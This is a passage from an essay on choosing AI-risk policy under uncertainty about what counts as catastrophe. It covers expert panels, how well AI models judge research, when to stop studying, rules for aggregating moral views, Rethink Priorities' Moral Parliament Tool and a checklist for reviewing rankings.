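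People who think they disagree about values may also be disagreeing about facts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score again. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23 per cent of the disagreements. Different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty caused 21 per cent. In another 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal.

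Across all judgements, discussion did not increase researchers' agreement with those outside their pair, which was 53 per cent before and 49 per cent after. Agreement reached 68 per cent only when the researcher felt strongly confident after talking. That figure comes from just 65 comparisons, but it suggests that an adviser should ask panel members how sure they are and not treat every vote alike.

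### Help from AI systems

An AI system could do this kind of study faster and more cheaply than a panel if its judgement were good enough. The evidence on whether it is good enough varies by task.

Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs of proposals from their researchers' clearest preferences and asked models to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. They estimate that experienced researchers would get 77 per cent right. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent, and the others, including the later Claude Opus 5, did about as well as chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

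Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests. The largest uses 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings and experts' ratings, times 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The other two test whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and whether it can reason about decisions that involve copies of itself. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6 on the combined index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

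In one of the 2025 examples, Claude Opus 4 made a bad judgement about an objection to a joke proof that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts. The proof's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of this objection at 0.9 out of 1. The experts rated it at 0 or 0.1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

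*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that further training improves a model's ratings, mostly by making it better at recognising weak critiques. Reconstructing an argument seems harder than rating one. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* Scores levelled off at around 0.5, though they suspected that the task format might be partly responsible.

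Models have already passed experts on research with measurable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models and human experts needed to reach a given result on fixed problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

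The adviser's question about definitions is closer to the tasks that models do badly. If a model were right about it as often as Fable 5 matched the researchers, its answer would be worth about 0.18 points, compared with 1.0 at the researchers' own rate of 77 per cent. Both values are generous, because the percentages behind them measure agreement with other people rather than correctness. A model that copied expert opinion perfectly would also copy the experts' mistakes. Asking the same model a hundred times would not help much, since its errors would tend to repeat.

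She can still use one to look for objections to each definition, discard the weak objections, and pass the rest to her panel. She can also easily check its consistency. If it gives a higher probability to "losing control is a disaster and extinction is worse" than to "losing control is a disaster", or if its answer changes when she reverses the order of the options, she shouldn't adjust her credences based on its answers.

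### When to stop

The basic rule is to keep studying until the expected gain from further study is smaller than the loss from delay. For illustration, the table assumes that the panel becomes more accurate the longer it works. The last two columns show the adviser's expected result if a later measure loses a tenth of its effect for each year of delay or for each quarter.

| Length of study | Panel's accuracy | Result before losses | A tenth lost each year | A tenth lost each quarter |
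|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 months | 65% | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.36 |
| 6 months | 73% | 3.00 | 2.85 | **2.40** |
| 1 year | 80% | 3.34 | **3.01** | 2.00 |
| 2 years | 84% | 3.53 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

With the slower losses, she should stop after a year. A second year would add 0.19 points before losses, but the extra delay would subtract about 0.35. With the faster losses, she should stop after six months.

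She should compare acting now with stopping the study at each later date, and start the study if any of those dates gives a better result. If she applied the rule one month at a time and the panel's accuracy after the first month was 55 per cent, its answer would still be worthless and she would have lost something by waiting, so she would give up just before the study became useful.

She should also limit what she spends on the panel. If her results are proportional to what she spends on the chosen measure, the limit for a panel that is right 80 per cent of the time is 1.14 ÷ 3.34, or about 34 per cent of her budget. With the lapsing pause on her list, the limit is about 3 per cent. At the accuracies in the table, no study, however short, justifies postponing that pause, even with the slower losses. She should recommend the pause now and have the panel report before the renewal vote.

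## Comparing the rules and checking the ranking

The adviser is ready to recommend the lapsing pause, but a minister may ask whether another rule would have changed her recommendation. The table shows her results so far. They all use the same forecast, and the rules that need weights use 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Rule | Original list | With the lapsing pause added |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | central project, long pause or testing, depending on the definition | the same |
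| Acting on the favourite definition | central project | central project |
| Averaging (MEC) on raw scores | long pause | lapsing pause |
| Moral parliament, most votes wins | central project | lapsing pause |
| Nash bargain, with doing nothing if talks fail | 9% long pause, 91% testing | lapsing pause |
| Nash bargain, with a weighted lottery if talks fail | 40% central project, 30% long pause, 30% testing | lapsing pause |
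| Maximin | testing | testing and the lapsing pause tie |
| Minimax regret | testing | lapsing pause |
| Averaging over her ranges of credence | no ranking between the long pause and testing | lapsing pause |

On the original list, each of the three interventions ranks first under at least one rule. Adding the lapsing pause removes most of the disagreement between the rules. The pause never ranks first under maxipok or the favourite definition, because it isn't the best option under any single definition.

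### What makes the rules disagree

The rules disagree mainly because an intervention can help under one definition of catastrophe and do harm under another. The milder forecasts tried earlier put rule by a few and stagnation at 15 per cent instead of 22. On those forecasts, the central project scores +5, +2 and +2 and the long pause scores +4, +7 and +2, so neither does harm under any definition. The adviser would choose the long pause by averaging, by minimax regret, and by a Nash bargain that falls back on doing nothing. Under maximin, the two would tie. She would still choose the central project outright only if she acted on her favourite definition.

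Unequal stakes change the choice under some rules but not others. An adviser who averages switches from the long pause to the central project when the multiplier on the extinction column reaches 9. Under minimax regret, she starts with testing, then switches to the long pause at 1.75 and to the central project at 12. Under the Nash bargain, her choice stays the same as the multiplier rises.

Whether a decision-maker can divide an option matters mostly for bargaining, because a donor can split her money as the bargain requires, while a government usually has to choose one policy.

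Under maximin and bargaining, the choice also depends on whether the list includes a weak option that every view accepts. Without testing on the list, the adviser would do nothing under maximin. She would also do nothing under a bargain that falls back on doing nothing, because the curtailed-potential representative would veto any chance of the other two interventions. Under averaging, she would choose the long pause with or without testing on the list.

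### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities built software, the Moral Parliament Tool, to compare rules like these. It uses worldviews such as utilitarianism and Kantianism instead of definitions of catastrophe. Each worldview gives weights between 0 and 1 to different kinds of beneficiary, to present and future individuals, to creating good things and preventing bad ones, and to values such as pleasure and justice. It also includes an attitude to risk. Each project has a *scale*, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects were fully valued, and a breakdown of where its benefits go.

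Suppose a project has a scale of 100, with 90 per cent of its benefits going to humans and 10 per cent to birds and mammals. Under a worldview that gives humans a weight of 1 and animals a weight of 0, 90 of the 100 units count. If the weight for animals is 0.5 instead, 95 count. The other weights reduce the figure in the same way, and the tool adjusts the result for the chance that the project fails, backfires or does unusually well. The user then assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to her credence in it, and picks a rule.

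For its main test, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community. In the community's 2019 survey, about 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. A quarter of these leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which counts preventing suffering but not creating pleasure. Rethink Priorities therefore gave two-thirds of the seats to delegates for utilitarianism and closely related theories. The delegates considered nine invented projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

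| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | catastrophic-risk projects |
| Averaging (MEC) | shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | spread across causes, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | spread most widely of all |

Some of these differences come from the set-up. Ranked-choice voting can fund only one project. The run also assumed diminishing returns, which encourages splitting the funding, although Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption. The survey asked people which view they identified with most, so the seats represent shares of a community rather than how unsure each member was.

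Ranked-choice voting can also discard a good compromise. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices until one option has a majority. In the adviser's parliament, the central project gets 40 first-choice votes, the long pause 30 and testing 30. The lapsing pause gets none, so it is eliminated first, even though every delegate prefers it to doing nothing. The result then depends on how the chair breaks the tie between the long pause and testing. If the chair eliminates the long pause, its votes move to testing, which wins with 60. If the chair eliminates testing, the central project wins.

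### Ten times the scale

Another test concerned the Cassandra Fund, an invented project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of shrimp welfare. Even so, it did not rank first under any worldview. When each worldview had the same number of seats, it did poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

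Rethink Priorities then made the scale ten times larger. The fund now did well under averaging and bargaining, but still not under approval voting, which scores each option by how many delegates find it good enough. The change doesn't affect the fund's score under some worldviews. For example, person-affecting consequentialism, as the tool defines it, counts only individuals who already exist, so a more valuable future doesn't raise the fund's score.

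Multiplying all of a view's numbers by ten doesn't change a Nash bargain, but here only one project's numbers grew, so it became better relative to its rivals. The adviser would see something similar if testing did twice as much as she forecasts. Testing would then score +2, +4 and +4 and average 3.2, ahead of the long pause at 2.2, but if she acted on her favourite definition, she would still choose the central project.

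Rethink Priorities concludes that, for the worldviews common in effective altruism, uncertainty about the facts matters at least as much as uncertainty about morality. The team could make Artists without Borders, its one humanistic project, rank first under almost every worldview by raising the project's scale.

### Invented projects and newer runs

A model with invented projects can show that changing the rule alone can move money from one cause to another, but not how often this happens with real budgets or which rule is right. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly because they produced intuitive rankings, so sensible-looking rankings are no evidence for the scales. The team also spent many hours discussing the settings and found it hard to agree.

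Newer runs address some of these worries. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues made five Covid projects the same size, so that six worldviews could differ only in their values. The rules still gave different results. Averaging put all the money into research on a new vaccine. A Borda vote, in which options earn points for their place in each delegate's ranking, chose outreach for existing vaccines. Approval voting divided the money between those two, though only half of the delegates approved of the result. Maximin spread the money almost evenly.

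The allocation also depends on assumptions about returns. In *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, when Clatterbuck (2025) assumed diminishing returns, averaging gave vaccine projects only a slight majority of the money, and maximin gave antiviral drugs a larger share than averaging did.

The run closest to a real budget covers four global health charities. Rethink Priorities took cost-effectiveness estimates for three of them from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the estimate for the fourth, Heifer International, from elsewhere. Heifer gives farm animals and training to poor families. When all the delegates used GiveWell's moral weights, averaging gave Heifer about 18 per cent of the money. Adding an equal number of delegates who also counted harm to farmed animals reduced its share, which was lower still under maximin.

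Other runs divide money between kinds of farmed animal or between ways of building the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities offers the movement-building run only as a template and doesn't endorse some of its key settings. An adviser on AI policy would have to build her own parliament, using definitions of catastrophe as the worldviews and taking the scores from her forecast.

### A rule for choosing rules

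If the adviser is 60 per cent confident in averaging and 40 per cent in bargaining, she needs another rule to combine the two. She may be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end. Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine.

One response is to stop after a single step. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that a rational person responds to her beliefs about what she has reason to do, and that her beliefs about what rationality requires make no difference. Using averaging as a simple example of the rule, he accepts that the adviser would have to average even if she were nearly certain that averaging was a mistake, because any general theory of rational choice has to apply to people who reject it. But he doesn't defend averaging against its rivals, so an adviser torn between averaging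 and a more cautious rule still wouldn't know which of them applies to her regardless of her beliefs.

Someone might stop even earlier and say that she should follow whichever definition is in fact right, however unsure she is. Tarsney objects with a case from the philosopher Podgorski, in which a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has two equally likely results, A and B. One theory values A at +1 and B at −2, and the other reverses those values, so the gamble averages −0.5 under each. Following the right theory therefore means choosing the safe option, whichever theory that is. But if A happens exactly when the first theory is true, and B when the second is, the gamble is certain to be worth +1.

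The case also shows a problem with tables like the adviser's, which would list the gamble at −0.5 in both columns. Using the same forecast in every column is safe only if she would learn nothing new about the facts from finding out which definition was right.

A second response is to keep applying the rules to their own ratings and hope that the answers converge. Suppose she finds the plain average as plausible as a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst score. The two rules give the long pause ratings of 2.2 and −1.4. Applying both rules to those ratings gives 0.4 and −0.5, and another round gives −0.05 and about −0.28. The gap shrinks by three-quarters each time, and both ratings approach −0.2. For testing, the ratings approach 1.4. She can therefore choose testing over the long pause without deciding between the two rules.

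Tarsney points out that this requires a lot. At every level she must give credence to only a finite number of rules, and all of them must rate every option on one numerical scale. Each rule's rating must also fall strictly between the highest and lowest ratings from the level below. Neither acting on a favourite theory nor maximin meets this last condition. If she gave maximin just 1 per cent of her credence at every level and plain averaging the rest, the long pause's rating would drift down to −5.

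Sepielli's own, more modest answer, as Tarsney reports it, is that people can act on a rule while their doubts stay in the background, just as a guitarist who wouldn't bet his life on which string is which can still play a chord without thinking about it. Sepielli grants that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they aren't being reckless. He does think that acting on an unproven rule about rules is less reckless than acting on an unproven moral rule.

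The most practical response is to choose the rule according to what the weights represent. If they are one person's credences, averaging is the natural rule. If they are the claims of different groups, there is a stronger case for bargaining or voting. Baum and Slavkovik make a similar distinction between moral and social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, and observe that work on aligning AI with human values often relies implicitly on social aggregation.

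But an official is usually both unsure herself and serving people who disagree. Knowing this doesn't settle which voting method she should use either. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which procedures they find fairest and which results they would accept without knowing how they were produced. Their answers would be useful evidence, but participants may disagree about procedures too, and someone would then have to choose how to count their answers. The official can at least choose her rule before she sees the scores, and publish the results under the other rules as well.

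### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to judge another person's ranking can't settle the regress, but can check the work.

1. Does every column rest on one forecast? A reviewer can test this from the scores alone. An option's disempowerment score minus its curtailed-potential score should equal the points it adds to the risk of stagnation, which for the long pause is 7 − (−5) = 12. If the two scores differ for a project that supposedly leaves stagnation alone, different people probably filled in the columns.

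2. Are the weights stated? GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages come 60 per cent from donors, 10 per cent from a stand-in for its staff and 30 per cent from years of life lost, so anyone can redo the sum with other shares. A ranking fails this check if it claims to balance all perspectives and gives no figures. It also fails if the weights are credences on one page and public opinion on the next.

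3. Is the scale named? In Rethink Priorities' charity run, one worldview multiplies the value of extra income by ten and leaves everything else alone. It scores Heifer at 8,183 and MiracleFeet, which treats club foot, at 3,633. GiveWell's weights give them 826 and 1,299. A plain average of the two worldviews puts Heifer first, by about 4,500 to 2,470. Dividing all of the income-focused numbers by ten leaves that worldview's ranking unchanged, but MiracleFeet then leads by 831 to 822. If the author can't say why one version is better than the other, the winner is an accident of units.

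4. What happens when each definition is removed? The reviewer drops one definition at a time and shares out its weight in proportion. On the original list, the long pause loses to testing without the extinction definition (1.0 to 2.0) and without the disempowerment definition (0.1 to 1.4). An author who says that the long pause wins "across a range of views" has therefore left something out. The lapsing pause does better. It stays first in both cases, and comes second to the long pause if the curtailed-potential definition goes.

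5. What happens when an option is added? There is nothing wrong if a better proposal takes first place. The warning sign is a change in the order of the *old* options, as when the hopeless world authority moved the long pause ahead of testing under minimax regret. The reviewer should also ask who wrote the list and whether anyone looked for a compromise.

6. Which assumption would reverse the top choice? A poor answer is that the result is "robust to reasonable changes", with no figure for any of them. By averaging on the original list, testing overtakes the long pause if the pause's risk of stagnation is above 24 per cent instead of 22, which is a very small margin for a forecast of this kind. The lapsing pause loses its lead once its own risk of stagnation rises from 14 per cent to 18. That would happen if there were an even chance of legislators renewing it for ever out of habit, so the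 reviewer's next step is to find out how often legislatures have let temporary laws of this kind expire.
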